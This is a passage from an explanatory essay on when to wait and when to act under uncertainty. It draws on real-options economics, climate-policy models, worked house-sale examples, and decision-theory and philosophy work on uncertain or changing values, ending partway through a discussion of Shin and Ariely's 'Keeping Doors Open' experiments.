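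Pindyck's model shows why waiting can look attractive. A government can adopt a policy that ends emissions at a fixed cost, while the harm done by each unit of pollution fluctuates at random. It should act when that harm reaches a trigger equal to the ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by a factor of the same form as the one for investment projects. The factor is again two if the harm has no upward trend and the interest rate and volatility are those of Pindyck's base case for investment. Adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. With the same figures, the trigger for a pollutant that never decays is half that for one that decays at 4% a year. But this is because permanent pollution does more damage in total, and the factor is still two.

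More recent work tends to favour early action, partly because it makes less optimistic assumptions about learning. *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate* (Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, 2025) finds that uncertainty leads to earlier investment in cutting emissions, and that this effect is stronger the longer people must wait to learn. The largest changes are in sectors such as heavy industry and agriculture, where cutting emissions is hardest.

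Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, assume that scientists will learn nothing more about the climate. They looked for the single plan that does best on average across 600 equally likely versions of the climate system, and compared it with the best plan for each version. The single plan typically reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions a decade earlier. The extra effort depends on how reversible the damage is. To limit permafrost thaw, the single plan more than doubles the carbon price in 2030, but to limit the speed of sea-level rise, which can slow down again, it raises the price only a little. Gasser and colleagues argue that scientists would have to learn very fast to change what governments should do in the near term.

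So the climate literature doesn't favour either side by default. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general argument for emitting more or less today. The answer depends on the costs and benefits over time, including how soon useful information will arrive and what will happen before then.

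### Deadlines, known and unknown

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a case in which inaction is the irreversible choice. Fertiliser and sewage drain into a lake, algae multiply, and after a certain point the trout may never return even if the pollution stops. They call a period *critical* if an authority that fails to act during it expects that nothing it learns later could make action worthwhile. Later information is then useful only to an authority that has cleaned up the lake, since it can always allow pollution again. Expecting to learn more therefore strengthens the case for acting now.

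Fisher and Hanemann's definition of a critical period depends on values as well as biology. The trout could die out without making the period critical, if the authority had enough other reasons to clean up the lake afterwards. The result also weakens if the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay. The authority then has some time to respond to news, and expecting that news can make it either more or less worthwhile to act today. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information will usually be worth more to an authority that has acted, but they leave that question to case studies.

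Personal decisions vary in the same way. A job offer that expires on Friday makes this week critical. Timing is also critical for an illness that doctors can cure only at an early stage, but the patient may not know when that stage will end. Having children is closer to the delayed case. A woman who waits a year at 25 will probably have many chances to reconsider, but at 40 she may not.

A daughter who lives abroad for five years loses that time with her ageing parents even if they are in good health when she comes back, and she also risks their dying while she is away. In a relationship, the other person is also deciding. Someone who wants two more years to be sure about marrying may find that their partner was sure much earlier and has left.

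### If the sale may fall through

Suppose there is a probability *d* that the sale will fall through for good while the owner waits, whichever way the move would have turned out. Waiting was worth 6. It is now worth

6 × (1 − d)

because if the sale falls through she keeps the house, which is worth 0. Selling now is still worth 3.2. Waiting is therefore right only while *d* is below 2.8/6, or about 0.47.

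This risk reduces the quasi-option value from 4.8 to 4.8 × (1 − *d*), because news is useless to the owner if she can no longer sell. It also raises the cost of delay from 2 to 2 + 1.2*d*, because she may lose the average gain from selling later. If *d* is 1, she must sell now or never, and she should sell now because 3.2 is more than 0.

Even a small monthly risk eventually adds up to more than the 0.47 limit. If the chance of losing the buyer is 5% a month and the other numbers are unchanged, waiting for the news is worthwhile if it takes no more than 12 months. At 10% a month, the longest worthwhile wait is five months. Similarly, in the real-options case where a firm should wait to invest until a project is worth twice its cost, a 5% yearly chance of losing the opportunity lowers that trigger to about 1.6 times the cost.

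Waiting now puts the good outcome at risk, so its size also matters and Bernanke's bad news principle no longer applies. If the good outcome were 100 instead of 10, she should wait only if *d* were below about 0.05. A person who stands to gain a great deal from a change should wait only if the risk of losing the chance to make it is very small.

It also matters whether she is more likely to lose the buyer when the move would have gone well or when it would have gone badly. If it would have gone badly, losing him does her no harm, because she would have turned him down anyway. If she would lose him only when the move would have gone well, an overall 0.28 probability of losing him is enough to make waiting a mistake. This is a realistic worry with jobs and homes, because the plainly good ones go quickly.

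She could also pay the buyer for a binding promise to hold his offer. If *d* is 0.3, waiting is worth 4.2 without the promise, so the promise would be worth up to 1.8 to her. If *d* is 0.6, she would otherwise sell now for 3.2, so the promise would be worth up to 2.8. An applicant who asks an employer for another week, or a student who asks a university to hold a place for a year, wants the same kind of promise without paying for it.

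### Children and college

*Real options and demographic decisions* (Iyer and Velu, 2006) applies real-options theory to the timing of children. Having a child is one of the least reversible decisions a couple can make, so uncertainty gives them a reason to postpone it. But uncertainty can also be a reason to have a child sooner, because children can be a form of insurance. The paper presents no empirical evidence for its theory. The theory is also hard to test because the two effects can cancel out, so a survey that found no link between uncertainty and births would not refute it.

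*Childbearing Postponement* adds the biological clock. In its model, having a child makes a woman's future income less certain, especially if she is highly educated. This effect alone can explain why educated women have their first child later and more often have none. The paper also uses the model to estimate the effects of two hypothetical policies. Free medically assisted reproduction would leave fewer women childless but hardly change the age at first birth. Insuring mothers against income loss would lower that age considerably. In terms of the house example, assisted reproduction reduces *d*, and insurance makes the bad outcome less bad. Either could help a woman who wants to avoid missing her chance, but only insurance gives her much reason to have a child sooner.

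A young person who wants to keep their options open may do better to enrol in college than to wait. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange treats college as a series of decisions, in which students who enrol learn about their ability and tastes and can then continue or leave. Stange estimates that this flexibility accounts for 14% of the total value of the opportunity to attend college for the average American high-school graduate. It is worth most to students of moderate aptitude, just as news in the house example was worth most when selling and staying looked about equally good.

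*The Option Value of Human Capital* notes that students also have the option to graduate and take a job that does not require a degree. This option and the option to drop out make a very low wage less likely than comparing only average wages and their spread would suggest.

Staying out of college does not usually close the option for good either. In a long-running American survey of people who were young in 1979, 16% of those with a bachelor's degree finished it after age 30. Someone who delays college loses years of higher earnings and perhaps some willingness to study, but the risk of losing the chance is much lower than with an expiring job offer. Stange's 14% also means that most of the value of college comes from its ordinary expected benefits, so a student who is sure to dislike it should not enrol merely because they could leave.

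### Do people wait too long?

These models show when people should wait. In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt tried to find out whether they wait too long. He set up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, and the other meant not making it. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

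Nobody had to follow the toss, and many did not. But people facing important decisions were much more likely to make a change if the toss favoured it, and people whose toss favoured change were happier six months later than those whose toss favoured the status quo. People who choose to leave a job may differ from those who stay. Comparing people by the result of their toss avoids this problem, but it understates the effect of making a change, because the toss altered only some people's choices. For example, if it altered one choice in ten and raised average happiness by 0.2 points, the people whose choices it altered would have gained an average of 2 points.

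If people judged such decisions well, those who were torn enough to toss a coin should have done about equally well whether or not they made the change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. But his participants were volunteers, and many came from the audience of his *Freakonomics* books and podcast. They reported their own happiness, and people whose change had gone well may have been more willing to answer. They were also undecided, so the result is weak evidence about people who have a clear reason to stay.

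Real-options theory suggests another reason to be careful with early survey results. Suppose the early gain from selling the house were 4.8. Selling now and waiting would both be worth 6, so the owner could reasonably toss a coin. Owners who sold would be ahead by 4.8 in the first period, but in the second they would get 1.2 on average, while those who waited would get 6. A survey in the first period would make waiting look like a mistake when it was not. Similarly, six months may be too short for people who stayed in a job or a marriage to benefit from what they learned by staying.

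Research on regret also gives Levitt's conclusion some support, though it is weaker evidence. In an experiment reported by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1982, most people thought that an investor who lost money by switching shares would feel worse than one who lost the same amount by failing to switch. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994) that this difference reverses with time. When they asked people about their greatest regret of the past week, the answers were split almost evenly between actions and failures to act. When they asked about people's whole lives, 84% named something they had not done. Mike Morrison and Neal Roese surveyed a representative sample of 370 American adults for *Regrets of the Typical American* (2011) and also found that regrets about inaction lasted longer.

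Lasting regret does not prove that inaction was the wrong choice. A man who never proposed can go on imagining a happy marriage, while one who married the wrong person knows what went wrong and may have divorced, learned something or found consolation in his children. Gilovich and Medvec gave similar reasons for the pattern. People who expect to feel this regret have a reason to act, since regret is unpleasant, but the regret is not an unbiased measure of what they missed.

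### Waiting and drifting

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described another way people can lose an option, which she calls *drifting*. A person who drifts carries on with ordinary life one small step at a time and never faces the large decision that the steps add up to. She contrasts this with *opting*, in which a person makes a decision knowing that it will change who they are and that they cannot undo it, and keeps thinking about the life they did not choose. Someone can drift into a change, for example by extending a stay abroad until they have emigrated, or drift past one, for example by remaining childless without ever quite deciding to.

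Waiting a little longer is rarely a serious mistake on any single day, so it is easy to keep putting off a decision. Pindyck's government could defer its policy for a month, and the result would be one more month of emissions. An owner with a 5% monthly risk of losing her buyer is right that another month will probably do no harm, but if she waits a year, her chance of losing him is 46%.

Drifting also loses the benefit that justified waiting. The quasi-option value of 4.8 assumes that the owner will look at the news and act on it. Suppose she reconsiders only with probability *u* and otherwise stays in the house out of habit. If there is no risk of losing the buyer, waiting is worth 6u, so she should sell now unless *u* is above about 0.53. If the chance of losing the buyer is 0.2, *u* must be above two-thirds. An owner who knows that she tends to put things off should therefore set a date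 for deciding and work out what she hopes to learn by then, because if she can't think of anything, she is probably not waiting for information.

### When delay protects people

But people sometimes make irreversible choices because someone is pressing them, or because they are angry, elated or exhausted. A seller may invent a deadline to stop the customer from thinking. Levitt's participants had presumably been undecided for some time, so his results offer little guidance to someone who wants to resign an hour after a quarrel with a manager.

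A short delay can help here because it costs so little. Suppose the owner can sleep on the buyer's offer and still receive the whole early gain of 2 if she accepts in the morning. By then she will have a better idea of whether she would be happy to have moved, and her view will be correct with probability 0.7, whichever outcome is the true one. If she follows it, the offer is worth

0.6 × 0.7 × 12 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.84

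where 12 and −10 are the good and bad outcomes with the early gain included. This is more than the 3.2 she would get by accepting tonight. She should wait if the chance that the buyer will withdraw overnight is below one in six.

If her view in the morning would have a probability of 0.64 or less of being correct, she should accept tonight even if the buyer is certain to wait, unless she would do equally well by ignoring her morning doubts. If her morning view were certain to be correct, waiting would be worth a risk of up to 56% that the buyer won't wait. So the case for sleeping on a decision depends on how much the night will improve her judgement and how real the deadline is. A stranger's demand for an answer by midnight is weak evidence that the chance will disappear then. A surgeon's warning that a tumour may soon be inoperable is much stronger evidence, and the patient's fear probably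 won't pass in a week.

The possibility of a passing mood justifies waiting a few days, but a longer delay needs a different reason because opportunities can keep disappearing for years. Someone who has wanted to leave a job every month for two years has already ruled out a passing mood. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if they will learn something else, such as the result of a promotion round.

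The law sometimes lets people take time to decide without risking the loss of an offer. American federal rules let buyers cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days. The buyer can accept at once and think it over afterwards, though a right to cancel may also affect how content people are with their choice. The owner of the house could ask for a similar clause that binds the buyer tonight but lets her withdraw until the end of the week. If her view has a 0.7 probability of being correct and she would otherwise have accepted at once, the clause would be worth up to 0.64 to her.

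## What changes when people are uncertain about their own values rather than about facts?

The owner of the house may know the buyer's price, the rents in the other city and the terms of her new job, and still not know whether she wants to leave. The models described so far can treat this doubt like uncertainty about facts, because θ, the unknown that an authority learns by the second period, could stand for her wishes instead of the price of electricity. That works if she will turn out to have definite wishes and waiting will reveal them. Economists have built models for this case, but philosophers have given reasons to think that many personal decisions don't fit it.

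### Choosing a menu for a future self

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who worked on long-range planning, wrote a discussion paper on the subject, *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), published in 1964. At a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he gave the example of a planner who builds equipment that suits many kinds of production, although specialised equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew what people would want. He thought the idea mattered in practice but was hard to formalise, and said his own speculations "did not carry very far".

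Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, supplied the missing theory. A person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. She never thinks a menu worse for being longer, and she may prefer a menu with two dishes to either dish alone. Kreps proved that someone who chooses menus in this way, under mild conditions, behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. If she will have taste s with probability pₛ, and Uₛ(b) is what item b is worth to her under that taste, a menu M is worth

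V(M) = Σ pₛ × max over b in M of Uₛ(b)

For example, suppose she is booking a restaurant for a night several months away, and two tastes are equally likely.

| Taste on the night | Fish only | Steak only | Fish and steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants something light | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Wants something filling | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 | 9 |

The restaurant that serves both is worth 2.5 more to her than the fish restaurant. If she already knew her taste, the restaurant that serves both would be worth no more to her than one that serves only her favourite dish.

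The 2.5 is a quasi-option value, calculated with the formula of Arrow, Fisher and Henry but with uncertainty about tastes in place of uncertainty about facts. An owner who keeps her house can sell or stay in the next period, while one who has sold no longer has a choice. If the owner will know by then which she prefers, having both options is worth 6 and having already sold is worth 1.2, as before.

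Under Kreps's theorem, quite different sets of possible tastes can explain the same choices between menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by adding lotteries to the menus, such as a coin toss between fish and steak. Two sets of tastes that match on the plain dishes will usually differ on some lottery, so a person's choices between these richer menus reveal which future tastes she allows for. She doesn't have to list the events that might change her mind. She may know only that something could happen and still behave as if she had a definite set of future tastes.

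### When a shorter menu is better

Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a longer menu is never worse. In their model, some possible tastes can count negatively, so the person would rather be unable to satisfy them.

The best-known version of this idea is about lunch. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001), a person who prefers a vegetarian meal in the morning knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. Let u measure how good each meal is by her morning judgement, and v how tempting it is. A menu M is worth

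U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v, but resisting a more tempting meal lowers her utility. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 3. She will choose the vegetarian meal, because 5 is more than 4, but resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 3, so a menu with both meals is worth 2 to her, compared with 5 for the vegetarian meal alone. If the hamburger's v were 6, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth only 1.

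Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a menu combining two others is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For example, someone who doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or salty may do worse with both snacks in the cupboard than with either one alone.

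The lunch example is a problem for the theory of quasi-option value because the same craving fits both models. In Kreps's model, the wish for a hamburger is a taste the diner will be glad to satisfy, so she should keep hamburgers on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer treat the wish as a temptation, so she is better off with hamburgers off the menu. She can choose the right menu if she knows which kind of wish it is, but someone who is unsure of her own values may not know. If the owner of the house longs to sell after a lonely winter, she may have discovered what she wants or may only be lonely.

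Some economists favour giving people more options when they are uncertain about their own values. Robert Sugden proposed judging people's freedom by their opportunities, even if their preferences are incoherent. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) objects that this standard assumes people who are uncertain about their future preferences will reject any self-constraint, and argues that this assumption lacks psychological substance. People who give a friend their cigarettes to look after are a simple counterexample.

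### Forests for people with other tastes

Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole generations. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, note that earlier work on option value ignored the possibility that people not yet born will value nature quite differently. They may value it more, as people in industrial countries have come to do within a few decades, or they may be content with a more artificial world.

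In Beltratti and colleagues' first model, people use up a fixed stock of something like oil. At some unknown date, their tastes will change, and the benefit of consuming it will rise or fall by a certain proportion. The paper proves that if the possible rise and fall balance out on average, people should use the oil exactly as fast as if their tastes were never going to change. A possible change in tastes is a reason to conserve only if the possible rise outweighs the possible fall on average.

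This isn't a real counterexample to Arrow and Fisher, even though consumption is irreversible and people will learn something, because what they learn doesn't affect what they do. Suppose someone has a cake to eat over today and tomorrow, and tomorrow she is equally likely to enjoy cake 50% more or 50% less than today. Either way, she will eat whatever is left. On average, a slice she saves is worth the same as it would be if her tastes were fixed, so she should divide the cake as if they were.

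A forest is different because people value it standing as well as cut. In the second model, a change in tastes affects how much people value the remaining stock, and they can respond by cutting more or by stopping. The prospect of such a change can lead today's planner to preserve more or less than if tastes were fixed. The planner preserves less if there is only a small chance that people will come to value the forest more. So the claim in *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation holds only for some patterns of uncertainty.

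### Will waiting teach her what she wants?

A survey of the canyon has a fair chance of turning up the information people need. Reflection is less reliable, since a person can spend a year thinking about whether to move without getting any closer to an answer.

Suppose that waiting reveals the owner's wishes only with probability q. If it doesn't, she will sell in the second period anyway, for an average of 1.2. Waiting is then worth

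6q + 1.2(1 − q) = 1.2 + 4.8q

The quasi-option value has fallen from 4.8 to 4.8q, and the cost of delay is still 2, so she should wait only if q is more than about 0.42. If the period is a year and her chance of an insight is the same each month, that chance must be at least 4.4%.

She can also learn about q. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she has a 20% chance each month of working out what she wants and that she will never work it out. Her chance of learning within a year is 47%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the year passes without an answer, she will very probably never work it out, and her chance of learning in the following year is only 6%. A second year of waiting would not be worthwhile, even though she is exactly as unsure about what she wants as she was at the start.

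*Preference Discovery* (2018) gives a reason to expect a low q for large decisions. Its theory assumes that people learn their tastes by trying things, and that trying something new means forgoing something else. Under these assumptions, people learn their preferences for some goods over time but never for others. Learning is less likely for people who are impatient, risk-averse or poor, and for goods that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. Moving to another city has all three of those features of goods. The owner may learn more by spending the year on a trial, such as renting there, than by thinking about the move, and may do better as a result if the trial is cheap and accurate enough.

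### Do her possible selves share a scale?

In the house example, the woman gains 10 if she turns out to love her new life and loses 12 if she turns out to miss the old one. If only the facts were uncertain, she could compare the two outcomes using the same tastes. But here her tastes differ between the outcomes, so it is unclear what makes a loss of 12 to one possible self larger than a gain of 10 to another.

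*On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (Witsenhausen, 1974) describes a committee that meets regularly to review a long-range policy and whose preferences change between meetings, much as the criteria for judging American energy policy changed between 1953 and 1973. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so if a planner adds up the committee's utilities at different dates, the total depends on the choice of units.

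Let λ be the factor by which the owner should multiply the loss of 12 to put it on the same scale as the other numbers. Selling now is then worth 8 − 4.8λ, while waiting is still worth 6, because she would not sell in the bad case. The early gain needed to justify selling now falls from 4.8 to 4.8λ when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.4 it is 1.92, and her early gain is 2, so she should sell now. She can reach this result without doubting the probabilities, if she thinks the self who would regret the move would be hurt only 40% as badly as the figure of 12 implies.

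The owner's choices can't settle the matter. A 40% chance of losing 12 and a 60% chance of gaining 10 contribute −4.8 and 6 to her total. An 80% chance of losing 6 and a 20% chance of gaining 30 contribute the same amounts, so she would make the same decision in either case. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that this is why standard models of menu choice cannot separate tastes from beliefs. He tries to separate them by letting a person's choice of menu depend on observable circumstances.

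This hardly matters for the owner's decision, because she needs only the products of probability and loss, but it matters to anyone who advises her. Suppose an adviser finds good evidence that the chance of regret is 20%. If the loss is 12, the owner should still wait, because 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 is more than 2. If the loss is 6, she should sell now.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to fix the scale. The simplest is the *zero-one rule*, which gives each self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. With only two outcomes, moving and staying, this makes the stakes equal for both selves. If the gain is 10, the loss is also 10, and the owner should wait because 0.4 × 10 is more than 2. But the rule assigns the same stakes to a self who would slightly prefer the old house and to one who would be miserable without it.

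### Experiences that change the person

All of this assumes that the owner has, or will have, tastes that she can discover before she acts. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can do this for many of life's largest decisions. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), a summary of her 2014 book, she imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like.

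Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. For example, someone who has never seen colour cannot know what red looks like. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences or sense of who they are. A *transformative experience* is both. Her examples include having a child, emigrating and joining the military.

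Paul starts from the ordinary idea that a careful person imagines each possible future, asks how good it would be to live it and chooses the better one. If an experience is epistemically transformative, the person can't accurately imagine a future that includes it. If it is also personally transformative, they don't know what they will care about afterward. Someone who declines the experience doesn't know what they are missing either. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul therefore concludes that neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice if it is based on what the person expects having a child to be like.

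Paul argues only that such choices cannot be rational on what she sees as our culture's model of rational decision-making (Bykvist and Stefánsson 2017, *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*). A person could still choose on other grounds, such as a duty to a relative or the cost of childcare. Paul also suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. An owner who wants to move for that reason gains nothing by waiting, because she can discover this only by moving.

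Critics reply that people can know enough in advance. Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) defends relying on what others report. Sharadin's *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) argues that a person can form reasonable expectations from other facts about an experience without knowing what it feels like. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in 2013 that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child, and repeated the objection in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025).

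Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to change the theory to meet Paul's challenge. A person who doesn't know how much they would value an outcome can assign probabilities to the possible values, as they would with any other unknown. The house example already uses this method. If 60% of people like the owner are glad they moved, she can use 0.6 as her probability of being glad, even if she can't imagine life in the new city.

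Paul answers that even the correct probability of a certain amount of joy and stress would not tell a person what the life would be like, which is what they wanted to know. That is a limitation for someone who wants to understand their choice, but it is less clearly an obstacle to choosing well, because expected value depends only on how good and how likely the outcomes are.

Statistics about other people make the calculation possible again, but they don't restore the economic case for waiting, because they are available today. If the owner can learn the rest only by moving, q is zero and she has no reason to wait. The more transformative an experience is, the less a person can gain by postponing it to find out whether they would like it.

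### Values that the choice creates

Testimony has another weakness. Dracula's recruits may sincerely say they are happy, but the bite may have changed what makes them happy. Parents and emigrants can change in the same way, though usually more slowly. Their satisfaction shows that the new life suits the people they have become, but it is weaker evidence that the choice was good by the values they had before.

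Suppose the owner is certain that moving will change her values. By her present values, living in the new city is worth −12. Once she has moved, she will value it at +10. She has nothing to learn, so the quasi-option value is zero. But the decision is still difficult, because she doesn't know whether to use her present values or her future ones.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person whose values may change should decide as if they were a collective of their past, present and future selves. On his account, the value of each outcome is a weighted sum of its values to those selves, and the person combines these sums with their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Pettigrew came to the problem after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He knew that he might come to value time with a child more than the time with friends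 that he would lose.

If the owner gives weight w to her future self and the rest to her present self, selling now is worth

2 + 10w − 12(1 − w) = 22w − 10

She should sell if w is more than about 0.45, and otherwise keep the house. With equal weights, selling is worth 1. Her younger self, who bought the house intending to grow old there, would also have valued the move at −12. If she gives that younger self a fifth of the weight and divides the rest equally, selling is worth −1.2. Whatever the weights, selling later is worth 2 less than selling now, so waiting is never the best plan.

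The proposal's usefulness depends on how much weight each of a person's different selves gets. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew does offer further guidance, such as giving more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to one's present ones. In his example, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows he will want the money for himself when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the promise, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, though her later values are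 arguably better. Burri adds that decision theory may not be able to do much more than this.

Some choices would leave a person dissatisfied either way. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards above the novel's quality, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Asking which choice she will be glad of afterwards therefore doesn't help her decide.

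People's approval of a choice can be misleading when making the choice guarantees that they will approve of it. In a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them, Pettigrew discusses a concern raised by Paul and Sunstein. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. But if the nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, they may approve afterwards only because the experience has changed their values.

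The same difficulty arises with forests. *Endogenous Future Preferences and Conservation* (Cunha-E-Sá and Costa-Duarte, 2000) changes the model of uncertain future tastes so that the new tastes depend on the state of the environment when the change happens. The best policy then preserves less. If people who grow up without forests come to care less about them, a planner could excuse clearing the land by saying that nobody will miss it. Whether that is a good excuse depends on whose values should count, and modellers have to assume an answer to that before they can work out the best policy.

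### When information would not settle it

The owner might remain undecided even with complete knowledge. Chang (2015) opens an essay on transformative choices with a joke in which an angel offers the head of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. She chooses wisdom, thinks for a while and says she should have taken the money. Chang then asks what such a choice transforms and how it can be rational.

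Chang explains hard choices partly by arguing that two alternatives can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better than the other but they are not equally good either. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. If a career in music and one in law were exactly equally good, an extra $100 for choosing one would make it the better option. But someone torn between them may be just as torn after the offer of $100. Other philosophers call such alternatives incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable, and that being on a par is a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equal".

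The formula for quasi-option value takes the larger of two numbers in each case, but if two lives are on a par, there is no larger number to take. Suppose the outcome the owner feared is really a different life, on a par with staying. Learning that she would have that life gives her no reason not to sell. By Bernanke's rule, waiting is worthwhile only if it may reveal that selling would be a mistake, and here it would not be. She would do better to sell now and collect the early gain, since a sale will either turn out well or lead to a life no worse than the one she left.

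Usually only some of the outcomes will be like this. Suppose half of the 0.4 probability is a clear loss of 12 and the other half is a life on a par with staying. The chance of a real mistake is then 0.2, and she should still wait because 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which is more than 2. If only a quarter of the 0.4 is a clear loss, the product is 1.2 and she should sell. A person who is torn should therefore ask whether she fears making a mistake or only losing a good alternative, because waiting can't prevent the second.

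### Which assumptions does the case for waiting need?

If the owner loses nothing by waiting and will later choose according to whatever tastes she turns out to have, keeping the house is at least as good as selling it, whatever those tastes are. This part of the economic result requires no probabilities and no common scale for comparing her possible selves. She needs both once waiting means giving up an early gain of 2, because she must then weigh that gain against a loss to a future self she may never become.

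Even then, rough figures are often enough. With both corrections, waiting is better if 4.8 × q × λ is more than 2. Waiting is still better by 0.4 if she has an even chance of learning what she wants (q = 0.5), or if she is certain to learn but the loss is half as large as she thought (λ = 0.5). If both are true, selling now is better by 0.8, so two moderate doubts together can reverse a decision that neither would reverse alone.

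The theory assumes that the person who chooses later is entitled to use the values she has then, and that today's choice does not produce those values. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone who hasn't yet worked out how much she likes her house. But if she expects to be tempted, or expects moving to change her, she has to decide which of her wishes to act on before she can calculate what keeping the option open is worth.

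## Do people overpay for open options, and are they less content with them?

In the theory, an open option is worth only what its owner can later do with it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes pay to keep an option that is no use to them, which suggests that they may keep options open too often. There is also evidence that people like what they have chosen less while they can still change it. If so, an open option has a drawback that the house example leaves out.

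### Do people lean the right way?

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the prospect of information as the theory recommends. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested Henry's result on students, who made a portfolio choice and later an investment decision. When the students expected more information before the second choice, they made the first one more flexible, and Rauchs and Willinger concluded that the data strongly supported the irreversibility effect. Their companion paper (Willinger and Rauchs, 1996) added that people can show the effect without maximising expected utility. A student may keep some flexibility as a rule of thumb.

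Similarly, Corrigan (2004) found in *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?* that people's bids depended on how hard they thought it would be to delay or reverse the purchase outside the auction, as real-options theory predicts.

But people can be right to prefer flexibility and still pay too much for it. An experimenter can tell whether they overpay only if the option's value is known.

### Paying to stop a door from closing

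Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, built such a setting as a computer game. A player sees three doors and has 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opens a room, and each click inside the room pays a few cents, drawn at random. Moving to another room uses up a click and pays nothing. In the first experiment, all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, but the payments varied more in some rooms than in others. Players had to discover this by playing.

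The doors stayed open throughout for some players, while for the others, every click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it, but a door that the player ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good.

The 157 players switched rooms an average of 16.7 times when unused doors shrank and 7.5 times when the doors did not shrink. The most profitable strategy was to choose any room and stay there, which would have earned about $3. Players with shrinking doors earned about 14% less than that, and players with permanent doors about 8% less.

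Shin and Ariely do not treat these losses as proof of a mistake. A player who doesn't know what the rooms pay has a reason to explore, and keeping the doors open has a quasi-option value if they may vanish before the player finds out. But players with shrinking doors also switched more in their last ten clicks, when they had almost no time left to use what they learned.

In the second experiment, 105 people played with 50 clicks each. Some practised for 50 clicks first. Others first learned that the rooms paid the same on average and saw a graph of the possible payments. Players with either kind of preparation switched less overall, but shrinking doors still made them switch more. Some of this switching gave them very little information. A player would enter a neglected room, click once and go straight back, using three clicks to see one payment. Players did this an average of 0.36 times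 when doors shrank and 0.07 times when they did not.

The third experiment, with 86 people, tested whether players had overlooked the cost of a lost click. Some players also paid a 3-cent fee, shown on the screen, each time they switched. The fee reduced switching somewhat, but players with shrinking doors still switched 13.3 times on average, compared with 5.4 for the rest. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of a switch, but according to their list of payments, a click in this experiment was worth 10 cents on average, so the fee raised the cost by only about a third.

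In the last experiment, 91 people played with rooms that paid different amounts on average. Some players could bring back a vanished door, and one group could do so for free, with the same click they would have used to enter. They lost nothing by letting a door vanish, so keeping it open had no quasi-option value. They still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were motivated more by avoiding the unpleasantness of losing an option than by protecting their future flexibility.

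The groups in the second and fourth experiments had about 18 people each, too few to show that information makes no difference to the effect or that players are indifferent to the price of reviving a door. The result for free revival is more convincing because Shin and Ariely did find a difference there, although it rests on only about 40 people. The stakes were also tiny. In the first experiment, the shrinking doors cost the average player about 18 cents more.

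### Do the door games replicate?

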